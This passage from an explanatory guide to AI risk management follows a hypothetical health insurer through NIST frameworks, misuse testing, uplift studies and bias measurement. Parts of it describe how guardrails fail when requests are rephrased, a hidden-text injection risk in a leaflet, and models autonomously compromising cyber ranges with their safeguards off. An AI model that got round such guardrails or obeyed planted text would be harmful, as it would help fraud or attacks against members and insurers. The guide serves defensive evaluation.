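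- Four had partial coverage.
- One, intellectual property, was missing.

Comparing two lists of risks can reveal what one's own list lacks only if the comparison starts from the other list, because a missing risk has no row in one's own. Eticas reported intellectual property as a gap rather than count a weak match as coverage. Its list has an entry for leaks of confidential information, but it regards copyright and patent questions as outside what a system audit can measure.

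The people who did this check sell audits and were assessing their own work. They made the matches by hand, so another reader might score some of the twelve differently. The result also depends on how good NIST's list is. Their wider comparison suggests that the profile may cover some areas thinly. Of the eight categories that Eticas publishes, five have a close match in the profile, governance and transparency have only weak ones, and agentic AI, which covers systems that plan and take actions by themselves, has none. If the insurer later lets its assistant book appointments or submit claims, the twelve risks will not prompt anyone to consider mistakes such as booking the wrong appointment.

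The insurer can do the same check in an afternoon. For each of the twelve risks, it records the number of the entry in its own list that covers the risk, or the reason no entry does. Then it repeats the check with a list from another source, such as a public database of AI incidents.

### What the US government told NIST to remove

Entries can also be removed from a published list. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House tasked NIST with revising the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

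The plan's stated reason was that AI should respect freedom of expression, and that systems the government buys should reflect the truth rather than "social engineering agendas". An executive order signed the same day, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, gave examples, such as an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders. On this view, official guidance had pushed developers to trade accuracy for a political goal.

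The words at issue appear in few places in the framework's Core. Govern 3 prioritizes "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", Govern 3.1 recommends a diverse team, and Map 1.2 mentions demographic diversity. No subcategory contains the words "misinformation" or "climate change", although Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact. Removing these topics could change the Generative AI Profile more, since its information integrity risk is largely about false and misleading content, but the instruction names the AI RMF and does not mention the profile. The instruction also does not mention harmful bias, so on a literal reading Measure 2.11, on fairness, could stay as it is.

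Still, there are good objections to the change. NIST supported diverse teams on practical grounds, saying that people with different backgrounds are more likely to notice problems and question assumptions. If nobody working on the assistant speaks Spanish, the insurer may never think to check its Spanish answers. The government's own example also weakens the case for deletion. An image model that falsifies the race of historical figures produces false content and treats groups differently, and an organisation needs names for both problems to test for them. Companies may also take the deletions as permission to stop testing for bias.

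Editing a voluntary document does not change the laws against discrimination. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still prohibits discrimination in employment, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in lending and the Fair Housing Act in housing. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, including many health insurers. EU equality law is also unaffected.

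An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcement in disparate-impact cases, in which a rule that applies to everyone harms a protected group more than others without good reason. An unfair nursing ranking would most likely be such a case. Employees can still sue on that basis, because the order did not repeal the statutes and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

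NIST had not published a draft of the revision by early December 2026. It will number the new version 1.1 if the changes are minor and 2.0 if they are major. Until the revision is published, an organisation that cites the framework in a contract or policy should name version 1.0 and keep a copy, because the subcategories it relies on may change.

### Setting limits before the tests

Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation will accept to reach its aims. An organisation documents its tolerance under Map 1.5 of the AI RMF, but the framework does not set one. Where no law or industry rule sets a limit, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) recommends only that the organisation "define reasonable risk tolerance". NIST also acknowledges that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where people cannot agree on what level of risk is tolerable.

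If the insurer's chief medical officer and board cannot agree on how often the assistant may give bad advice about chest pain, working through the subcategories will not settle the argument. The sensible course is to withhold that function and have the assistant send every question about symptoms to a nurse.

If they do try to agree on a limit, no test can confirm "never", so the officer needs a rate. A rate is easier to judge as a number of people. Suppose 2,000 members a year describe emergency symptoms to the assistant. A limit of 1 in 100 would accept up to 20 of them being told to wait each year. The officer finds that indefensible and chooses 1 in 1,000, or two people a year. The stricter limit requires more testing. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, the insurer needs about 3,000 realistic test conversations without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.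 A limit of 1 in 100 would need only about 300. It is better to calculate these numbers before the testers have spent their budget.

Different harms need different limits, even when testers measure them in the same way. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade leaks of personal data by how often the model reveals the data. Their worst grade starts at 60% of attempts for data a user typed into the conversation, but at 30% for data the model memorized in training, because the person concerned did not know about the exposure. They call these figures a first attempt and accept that a single leak may be serious in a regulated setting, whatever the rate. A health insurer, for example, should probably ignore both percentages.

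EU law also requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Providers must judge the residual risk acceptable, but the law doesn't set a numerical limit either.

#### Should organisations choose their own limits?

The main argument for letting organizations decide which harms count and how much risk to accept is that AI uses vary widely. The AI RMF is for every industry, and an error rate that is harmless in a film recommender could kill people in a hospital. NIST adds that risk tolerances change over time, that some sectors already have their own definitions of harm, and that trying to eliminate all risk wastes resources that could go to the worst problems. NIST is also not a regulator, so any numerical limit it set would have been only advice.

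One objection to letting organisations set their own risk tolerance is that they often aren't the ones harmed. Measure 2.6 says a system should be safe and its residual risk should be one that "does not exceed the risk tolerance". An organisation can meet the second requirement by improving the system or by raising the tolerance. Two insurers could therefore follow the framework, run the same assistant and get the same test results, yet reach opposite conclusions about whether its risk is acceptable.

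In its 2022 comments on NIST's draft framework, the ACLU argued that it was unrealistic to expect companies, through voluntary adherence, to decide whether to seek profit from a tool they had already invested in. Without a regulator or a binding agreement, it wrote, companies would still have an incentive to pursue profit and leave others to bear the harm. It also objected to the draft's reference to what "society" will tolerate, because some people have power over a tool while others are exposed to it. EPIC (2022), a privacy organisation, urged NIST in its comments on the same draft to prioritise meaningful accountability.

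In the final text, NIST concedes much of the point about incentives, writing that use of the AI RMF alone will not "provide the appropriate incentives". It does set one outer limit. If a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment should stop until the risks can be managed. Its examples of unacceptable risk are severe harms that are already occurring, significant harms that are imminent, and catastrophic risks. But NIST does not define "severe" or "significant", and the ACLU had already asked how anyone would decide which risks were highest and lowest. The ACLU also noted that a tool may look low-risk only because few people use it yet.

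Ordinary corporate practice can make the problem worse. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (October 2026) announced draft guidance on fitting technology risks, including those of AI, into a company's overall risk management. Under the draft, organisations would express these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them. When a member never gets a nurse's call, the insurer may suffer almost no financial, mission or reputational harm. If executives see risks only in those terms, the harm that most needs attention will rank last.

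On balance, NIST was right not to set a single limit on acceptable risk in a document meant for every industry. But someone else then has to set limits, and where the harm falls on outsiders, a regulator or industry body is better placed to set a minimum standard than the company that profits. Until one does, an organisation can at least set its limits before testing, consult the people who would be hurt, and publish the limits.

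### The insurer's harm register

A harm register records these decisions in one table. The insurer's register has a row for each harm, with a first estimate of its likelihood and severity, as Map 5.1 requires. The estimate for the nursing ranking can draw on a case in the ACLU's comments, in which a medical care system used past spending to estimate need. The system underestimated the needs of Black patients because less had been spent on their care. The security team keeps a separate list of break-ins and stolen records. All the figures here are invented.

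| Harm | Who suffers it | First estimate | Limit for release | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant tells someone with emergency symptoms to wait | The member | Rare, possibly fatal | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 such conversations | Chief medical officer |
| The ranking passes over ill members who rarely see a doctor | Members, many of whom never use the assistant | Likely, serious over time | At least 90% as likely to get a call as equally ill members who go often | Chief medical officer |
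| Answers about cover are wrong more often in Spanish than in English | Spanish-speaking members and their families | Likely, moderate | A gap of no more than 2 percentage points | Head of member services |
| The assistant helps someone invent a claim | This insurer, other insurers and their customers | Occasional, moderate | Usable help in no more than 2 of 100 attempts | Head of claims |
| Hidden text in a leaflet makes the assistant give out a false phone number | Members who ring it | Uncommon, heavy loss of money | No unapproved number in any test | Head of security |

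The insurer dates the register and has each person in the last column sign it before testing starts. Suppose testing then shows that the ranking gives members who rarely see a doctor only 85% of the chance that others have. The chief medical officer can still approve the ranking, but has to lower the 90% minimum in writing and give a reason. Anyone who later reviews the decision can see both figures.

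## Testing for misuse

One row of the insurer's harm register is about people who use the assistant to invent a claim. They log in normally and break nothing. NIST separates "unauthorised access", which is generally an intrusion, from "unauthorised use", in which someone abuses access they were properly given. Testing for the second takes four steps:

1. Name who might misuse the system, and for what.
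2. Test what the model can do for that person.
3. Test whether the guardrails stop it. A guardrail is a rule about what a system may output, or the mechanism that enforces the rule.
4. Estimate how much the system adds to what that person could do anyway.

### NIST's guidance on misuse

The most detailed official guidance is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), from NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute. "Dual-use" models are large general-purpose models that could also do serious harm. The latest version is the second public draft, from January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records that the consultation closed on 15 March 2025 and lists no final text.

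The draft sets seven objectives. A developer should identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, add safeguards before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and publish what it did. The draft lists penetration testing under the third objective, to test how hard the model would be to steal.

NIST wrote the draft mainly for developers and for harms to public safety, such as those from weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of children. But the method also works for much less serious harms, such as false insurance claims, and NIST expects deployers to start from the developer's information and then manage the risks of their own use.

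Critics of the 2024 first draft doubted that developers could do all this. SIIA, a software industry association, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. NIST partly conceded the point in the second draft, which has a footnote accepting that some objectives may be out of reach for now and a section on why misuse is hard to measure. *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked for incident reporting and for attention to misuse that spreads through networks of AI systems. The second draft covers incident reporting, but none of its seven objectives deals specifically with such networks.

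NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. This is a different problem from misuse, in which someone asks for the action.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, keeps NIST's functions and subcategories and adds guidance under each, so a developer that already works with the AI RMF may find it easier to use. Under Map 1.5, for example, developers set thresholds for unacceptable risk. Under Measure 1.1 they use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities, and under Measure 3.2 they track risks that nobody can measure yet. The profile has no official standing, but the insurer can use it as a list of things to ask the developer for, by subcategory number.

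### Naming the actor and the aim

NIST calls the result of this step a threat profile. It states who the actor is, which harmful task they want to complete, how the model could help, and how the task leads to harm. One capability may need several profiles, because a lone criminal and a government would use it differently. The insurer might write three:

| Actor | Aim | Where the assistant might help | What the actor already has |
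|---|---|---|---|
| A member short of money | One payment for treatment that never happened | Explaining what a believable claim contains | Web search, free chatbots, their own past claims |
| An organised group with forty genuine memberships | Hundreds of small payments | Writing many different claims quickly | Other AI models, and experience of what insurers pay |
| A clinic's billing clerk | Payment for a costlier treatment than the patient had | Very little | Better knowledge of billing than the assistant has |

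The third profile probably needs no test. The first two need different tests, because the member may give up after one refusal, while the group will keep trying.

A profile should also break the harm into the tasks it requires. To profit from a false claim, someone has to choose a plausible treatment, write the claim, support it with documents, pass any checks and receive the money. The assistant can help with the first two. If the insurer phones the clinic about every large claim, better drafting may not produce many more payments. NIST makes the same point about weapons, where controls on physical materials may matter more than anything a model does.

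### Testing what the model can do

NIST recommends starting with tests that need few resources. If a model cannot do an easy version of a task, it very likely cannot do the hard version, and testing can stop there. Good performance on the easy version justifies a better test but does not show that the model is dangerous, since many models do well on written questions and then fail under realistic conditions.

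The testers also have to try hard. They should improve their prompts, give the model suitable tools and, where they can, train it further on the task. Otherwise the model may fail at the task only because the testers put in less effort than a criminal would.

For the insurer, a claims examiner could write forty questions that a dishonest member might ask and mark the answers against a written standard of "usable help". Ideally the examiner would do this with the guardrails off, but a deployer usually cannot remove refusals that the developer trained into the model. The insurer can ask the developer for results from a version without those refusals. It should still run its own questions, because its assistant can read the policy documents and may give details of the insurer's claims rules that the bare model could not.

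A recent capability finding comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test attack skills. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest range in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. According to the abstract of the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range represents a company network whose security design had been reviewed, and nobody had planted a way in.

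Progress has been fast. The AI Security Institute earlier reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra finished the harder range in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

The test conditions limit what can be concluded from this result. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Switching the safeguards off is right for this step, because the aim is to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them, but it also means the result does not measure how often the public version would help an attacker.

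Results also depend heavily on the choice of task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges graded "Hard", compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any graded "Elite", the hardest grade. GPT-6 Astra had passed another evaluator's hardest test on every attempt.

The British result matters mostly to the insurer's security team, and the head of claims learns nothing from it about false claims. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

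### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most advanced models use the results of misuse tests to decide which safeguards they need. A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which the developer has promised to take action, such as restricting access or protecting the model better from theft.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model met this threshold. The AI Security Institute's results are more relevant to the second condition than the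 first, because they come from one simulated network rather than many real critical systems.

Other developers have similar schemes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" and uses tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with weapons. Adding safeguards on that basis is sensible when tests are this imprecise, because a developer that waited for proof would add them too late.

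Thresholds make it harder for a developer to decide that an alarming result is acceptable after seeing it. But the developer chooses the threshold, usually runs most of the tests, and can rewrite the policy. A developer that cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold may still release the model with safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra.

None of these thresholds covers insurance fraud. A model can be far below all of them and still write convincing false claims, so the insurer cannot treat the developer's assurance that a model is "below threshold" as evidence about the fraud risk in its register.

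### Testing whether the guardrails hold

To test for misuse, the insurer uses the version of the assistant that members will get. NIST recommends giving a red team a defined goal, a measure of success, and at least as much information as a real attacker would have. The organisation should also compare the team's skill, time and money with the attacker's. If the team has less, the organisation can compensate by making the task easier, for instance by splitting it into parts. NIST also suggests waiving any terms of service that would forbid the testing.

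Suppose the insurer runs 1,000 scripted requests for help with a false claim, worded as an ordinary member might word them. A claims examiner judges eight of the answers usable, a rate of 0.8%, which is within the register's limit of 2%. The insurer then hires three people for a week, two of them former fraud investigators. By the third day they have found a way of asking that gets usable help in 31 of 50 attempts, or 62%.

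The register sets a limit of "no more than 2 of 100 attempts" but doesn't specify whose attempts, so it doesn't settle whether the assistant has passed. A fair estimate for the member short of money is 0.8%, but 62% is closer for the organised group, which needs to find the weakness only once and can then reuse it all year. The head of claims should have set one limit for each threat profile, and should now treat the 62% result as a failure. This pattern is common, and NIST describes safeguards as often "brittle" because a model trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply when somebody rephrases them.

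Tightening the guardrails can also block honest members, who ask many of the same questions. Someone who asks which documents a claim needs is almost always about to file a real one. An assistant that refused to discuss claims would pass any misuse test but be useless, so the insurer should run a few hundred honest questions alongside the dishonest ones and count the refusals.

### Estimating what the assistant adds

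Even usable help may do little harm if the person could easily have got it elsewhere. NIST calls the risk that a model adds its marginal risk. An uplift study measures part of this risk by comparing people who have the AI system with people who do not. For tasks that people and AI do together, NIST regards joint testing as the only way to get a directly meaningful measure.

The insurer recruits 100 volunteers who have never worked in insurance and assigns them at random to two groups of 50. Each volunteer gets two hours, web search, and a fictional member and policy, and has to write a claim for treatment that never took place. One group can also use the assistant. Nobody submits the claims for payment. Examiners read them mixed in with genuine ones, without knowing who wrote them, and a volunteer succeeds if the examiner would have approved the claim.

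With the assistant, 30 of 50 volunteers succeed (60%). With web search only, 24 of 50 do (48%). The gain is 12 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move the result, is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 50) ≈ 0.099, or about 10 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 12, so it runs from roughly −7 to +31. The study is therefore too imprecise to establish whether the assistant makes fraud much easier or even makes it harder.

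These results are compatible with a gain of 31 points, which would alarm any head of claims. Reporting only that the study "found no significant uplift" is therefore a mistake, and a likely one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 12 points, the insurer would need about 270 people in each group. It could have calculated this before recruiting anyone, once it had decided how large a gain would matter. If 540 volunteers are too many, the money is probably better spent on guardrails and on checking claims with clinics.

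A success rate also doesn't measure time saved, which can be the main effect. If the volunteers with the assistant finished in twenty minutes and the others needed ninety, the organised group could file several times as many claims with the assistant, even if both sets of volunteers succeeded equally often. NIST lists greater scale and lower cost among the ways a model can add risk, so the insurer should record completion times as well.

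The hardest choice is which tools the comparison group may use. Search engines now print AI-written answers above their results, so even "web search only" includes some AI. NIST's baseline includes existing AI models. Letting the comparison group use any free chatbot would probably shrink the measured gain, perhaps to nothing, and that would fairly answer whether this assistant makes matters worse. But if every company measures its product only against everyone else's, each may find that its own adds nothing, while fraud becomes easier every year. The insurer should run the comparison both with and without chatbots if it can, and otherwise state which one it chose.

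The baseline for measuring uplift also changes as open-weight models improve. Anyone can download and run these models without a company monitoring their use. In the AI Security Institute's internal cyber evaluations, they trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and the institute found a narrower gap by early 2026. An uplift result can therefore go out of date within a year even if the insurer changes nothing.

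More guidance may be coming. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft on 24 November, numbered SP 2400-801, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" again stands for super intelligence.)

### What red teaming can prove

A red team that gets the assistant to write one false claim has proved that this can happen in that version with those settings. The result does not show how often it happens, because red teamers look for failures and members mostly do not. Estimating the rate requires testing a sample that resembles real use. The failure may also exist even if the red team does not find it.

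In October 2024, around 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in an exercise that NIST ran with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that specialises in such tests. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. That is strong evidence that the systems' safeguards had many weaknesses. But the number itself means little, because it depends on how long people looked, what they counted as a separate way, and presumably how many people took part.

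The participants used the Generative AI Profile to guide their work and found some of its risk categories too loosely defined to use. If two testers cannot agree whether an answer belongs under "information integrity" or "confabulation", their counts for those categories are not comparable. An organisation adopting the profile should write its own definitions, with examples, before testing begins.

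NIST never published the report. According to *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (Knight, 2025), a *WIRED* article, it was one of several NIST documents on AI held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on anonymous sources familiar with the matter. Whatever the reason, companies did not get the results of a rare independent trial of the profile.

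In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025) drew eight lessons from Microsoft's work. One is that red teaming can find new harms, whereas a benchmark scores a model on harms that somebody has already defined. They also report that simple methods often work as well as sophisticated ones, so a test that tries only elaborate technical attacks will miss what real people do. They recommend automation to cover more ground, but consider human judgement essential for deciding whether an answer is harmful, especially in specialist fields and across languages. Their last lesson is that the work is never complete and that a realistic goal is to make attacks more expensive.

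These are the company's observations about its own products, without a comparison group. They are good advice on how to run a red team, but they cannot show that red teaming made the products safer.

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) studies the subject from outside the companies, using 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. It focuses mainly on who decides what counts as a failure. Most red teams test a finished system against harms that its owner has chosen. The report argues for involving the public more widely, including before a system is built. This goes further than Microsoft's advice to include people with relevant expertise, because experts can join a red team without a say in its goals.

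The insurer's own exercise had this weakness. Its three testers looked for false claims against the insurer, because the head of claims wrote their instructions. Nobody asked them to test whether the assistant would help a member's controlling husband find out which clinic she had visited. Someone from a domestic violence charity would probably have made that the first test.

The insurer can roughly estimate how many weaknesses its testers missed by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. If every weakness were equally easy to find, the total would be about 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four would remain. In practice, both teams find the easy ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so four is better treated as a minimum. It also covers only the kinds of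 weakness the teams were told to look for.

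## Testing for harmful bias

Harmful bias is a difference between groups, so a tester cannot see it in a single answer. The tester has to count the results for each group and then decide what should be equal across the groups. Deciding is harder than counting because there are several reasonable definitions of fairness, and they often conflict.

### What NIST asks for

Measure 2.11 does not specify a test method, but other subcategories limit the choice. NIST says tests involving people should represent the relevant population (Measure 2.2) and organisations should demonstrate performance in conditions similar to actual use (Measure 2.3). A developer's fairness results from another company's patients would not meet either condition.

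NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter for this function, suggests a more concrete procedure:

1. Identify the type of harm. Some people may miss out on something valuable, such as a nurse's call, or get a worse service, such as wrong answers in Spanish. A system may also stereotype a group or leave it out altogether.
2. Identify the groups that might suffer it, including overlapping groups such as older women.
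3. Measure the harm with a general fairness metric, if one fits, and with metrics made for the setting together with the people affected.
4. Look for differences that matter in context, and check how far they depend on the underlying data.

Breaking results down by group is called disaggregated evaluation. It can reveal poor performance for one group that an average would hide. If the insurer's assistant answers 97% of 9,500 English questions correctly but only 60% of 500 Spanish ones, its overall accuracy is still 95%. Organisations should also define what they will do if a difference between groups exceeds their limit.

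Consulting the people affected can change what the insurer counts. A member who works nights might point out that a call at 10 a.m. is useless, so the insurer should count calls answered as well as calls made. NIST also warns that a system can have balanced predictions and still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. In the insurer's case, a high place on the call list would not help a deaf member.

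### Comparing selection rates

Suppose the insurer tests its nursing ranking on its 2,500 members with heart failure. Group A is the 2,000 who see a doctor regularly, and group B is the 500 who rarely do. In one month, the ranking puts 400 members of group A and 70 members of group B on the nurses' call list.

The selection rates are 20% and 14%, so the selection-rate ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment practice, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact on a group. The rule has no legal force over a nursing list. Even in hiring, it is not the legal standard for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment laws, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". The EEOC plans to withdraw the part of its guidelines that contains the rule. According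 to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026.

The insurer should check whether chance could explain the gap. Overall, 470 of the 2,500 members were selected, or 18.8%. If both groups really had that rate, the standard error of the difference between them would be:

√(0.188 × 0.812 × (1/2,000 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.0195, or about 2 percentage points

The gap of 6 points is about three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. With a tenth of the data (40 of 200 members in group A and 7 of 50 in group B), the ratio would still be 0.70, but the gap would be only about one standard error, which chance often produces. Reports of a ratio should therefore include the counts behind it.

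### Adding need

A lower selection rate would be reasonable if group B were healthier. To find out, the insurer must measure members' need for care without using the ranking or medical bills, because members who rarely see a doctor have few medical records. Suppose nurses phone all 2,500 members over six weeks and rate their need with a fixed questionnaire, without seeing anyone's rank.

| | Group A | Group B |
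|---|---|---|
| Members | 2,000 | 500 |
| On the call list | 400 (20%) | 70 (14%) |
| High need | 300 (15%) | 120 (24%) |
| High need and on the list | 180 | 48 |
| High need but missed | 120 | 72 |

Group B turns out to be sicker. The false negative rate, the share of high-need members that the ranking misses, is 40% in group A (120 of 300) and 60% in group B (72 of 120). High-need members therefore have a 60% chance of a call in group A and a 40% chance in group B, so those in group B are 67% as likely to get one. The insurer's harm register requires this ratio to be at least 90%, so the ranking fails.

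The project manager might propose to fix this by adding 30 more members of group B to the list, which would bring the group's selection rate to 20% and the ratio to a perfect 1.00. But the ratio wouldn't show how many of the 120 people with high need were on the list. If none of the 30 had high need, the list would still include only 48 of the 120, or 40%. If all 30 did, it would include 78, or 65%.

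### Why the criteria conflict

Calibration is a third criterion. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score are equally likely to have high need, whichever group they belong to.

In the insurer's table, 45% of the group A members on the list have high need (180 of 400), compared with 69% of the group B members (48 of 70). Members of group B probably had to be sicker to get the same score. This isn't a full test of calibration, because people on the list have a range of scores, but it is a good reason to run one.

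Now suppose the insurer corrects the ranking so that it treats equal need equally. In both groups, 60% of high-need members get a call, as do 13% of everyone else, which is group A's current rate. Group B would then have 72 high-need members and about 49 others on the list. The two groups would have equal error rates, but group B's selection rate would be 24%, compared with 20% for group A. Listed members would also be more likely to have high need in group B (60%) than in group A (45%).

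This conflict does not come from the particular numbers. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), Chouldechova derived it from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − h) / h × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of a group with high need, m is the false negative rate, h is the share of selected members who have high need, and f is the false positive rate, meaning the share of members without high need who get a call. If p differs between two groups, f, h and m cannot all be the same for both groups unless the prediction is perfect. A better model can shrink the differences, but somebody still has to decide which difference matters most.

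That choice should depend on the harm. A nurse's call is a scarce benefit, so the main harm is that someone who needs a call doesn't get one, and the false negative rate measures how often that happens. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used the name "equality of opportunity" for the criterion that this rate be equal across groups, so that people who qualify have the same chance of being selected whatever their group. If the insurer used a ranking to pick members for a fraud investigation, the false positive rate would matter more.

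People who prefer calibration have a good counterargument. If scores are trustworthy, phoning the members with the highest scores reaches the most people with high need, while requiring equal false negative rates can mean phoning a healthier person in one group instead of a sicker person in another. But this argument works only if the score predicts need, and a score can easily predict something else, as a well-known case shows.

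### The algorithm that predicted cost

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the case that the ACLU cited to NIST, a commercial algorithm that a large hospital used to pick patients for extra care. They compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with the patients' medical records.

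At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses. If the algorithm had treated equally sick patients equally, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of that group instead of 17.7%.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm learned that difference and scored them lower.

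The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked calibration against cost would have passed it. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with health. The insurer should therefore ask its developer what the ranking predicts, and test the ranking against need even if the developer has shown that it is calibrated.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Working with the researchers, it then tried a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This is strong evidence that the bias came from what the algorithm was built to predict. The comparison used existing records, so it did not measure how much patients' health improved.

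A later review of 63 studies, *The Impact of Health Care Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Siddique, Tipton and colleagues, 2024), found that some care algorithms reduced disparities, some preserved or worsened them, and some had no clear effect. Of these studies, 51 were modelling exercises and only one was a randomised trial, so there is still little direct evidence of how the algorithms affect patients.

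Cost was a bad proxy for the outcome. Inputs can also be proxies, and NIST gives credit scores and ZIP codes as examples of data that may reveal a person's demographic group. Deleting race from a model's inputs therefore does not stop the model from using other data as a proxy for it. If the organisation also deletes race from the records its testers use, bias can become harder to find.

### When there is no decision to count

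The insurer's assistant also answers questions, and selection rates do not apply to its answers. The most common way to test answers for bias is to send a model pairs of prompts that differ in only one detail about the person, and compare the answers.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested for bias on a large scale in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions (31 with different descriptions of the patient and one with no description), and collected 1.7 million answers. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as having a high income. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors thought appropriate.

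People's writing can also reveal which group they belong to. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues added typing errors, extra spaces, and uncertain or dramatic wording to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. The four models they tested became about 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to care for themselves at home. The insurer has a similar worry, because its members write in a hurry and often in a second language.

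Paired prompts can mislead if they are too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen job applicants whose names suggested different races and sexes. Earlier work had suggested that a short instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% despite such instructions. The models favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, so a test only for bias in the other direction would have missed these gaps.

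*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) audits a hiring classifier one decision at a time and flags decisions above a set bias threshold for human review. A threshold tuned on one dataset transferred poorly to another, so the paper recommends setting a new threshold for each deployment, using examples that people have already labelled.

Developers often publish scores on bias benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, but these scores may not predict how biased a model will be in a deployer's own use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) measured gender bias in seven models with three standard tests, and then in three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users and producing exercises for people learning English. The model that looked least biased on a standard test was no more likely than one picked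 at random to be the least biased in a realistic task. The study covered only seven models and one kind of bias, so it does not discredit every benchmark, but it does show that a deployer needs to run its own test.

All four language-model studies from 2025 used models that are now well out of date. The studies' percentages are weak evidence about today's assistants, but the insurer can copy their designs.

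For the register's row on Spanish, the insurer could take 1,000 real questions, half of them first asked in Spanish, and have translators produce the other version of each. Bilingual staff then mark the answers. Suppose the assistant gets 20 questions wrong in both languages, 60 wrong only in Spanish and 30 wrong only in English. The error rates are 8% and 5%, a gap of 3 percentage points against a limit of 2. For paired questions like these, the standard error depends on the questions where the two answers differ:

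√(60 + 30 − (60 − 30)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0094, or about 0.9 points

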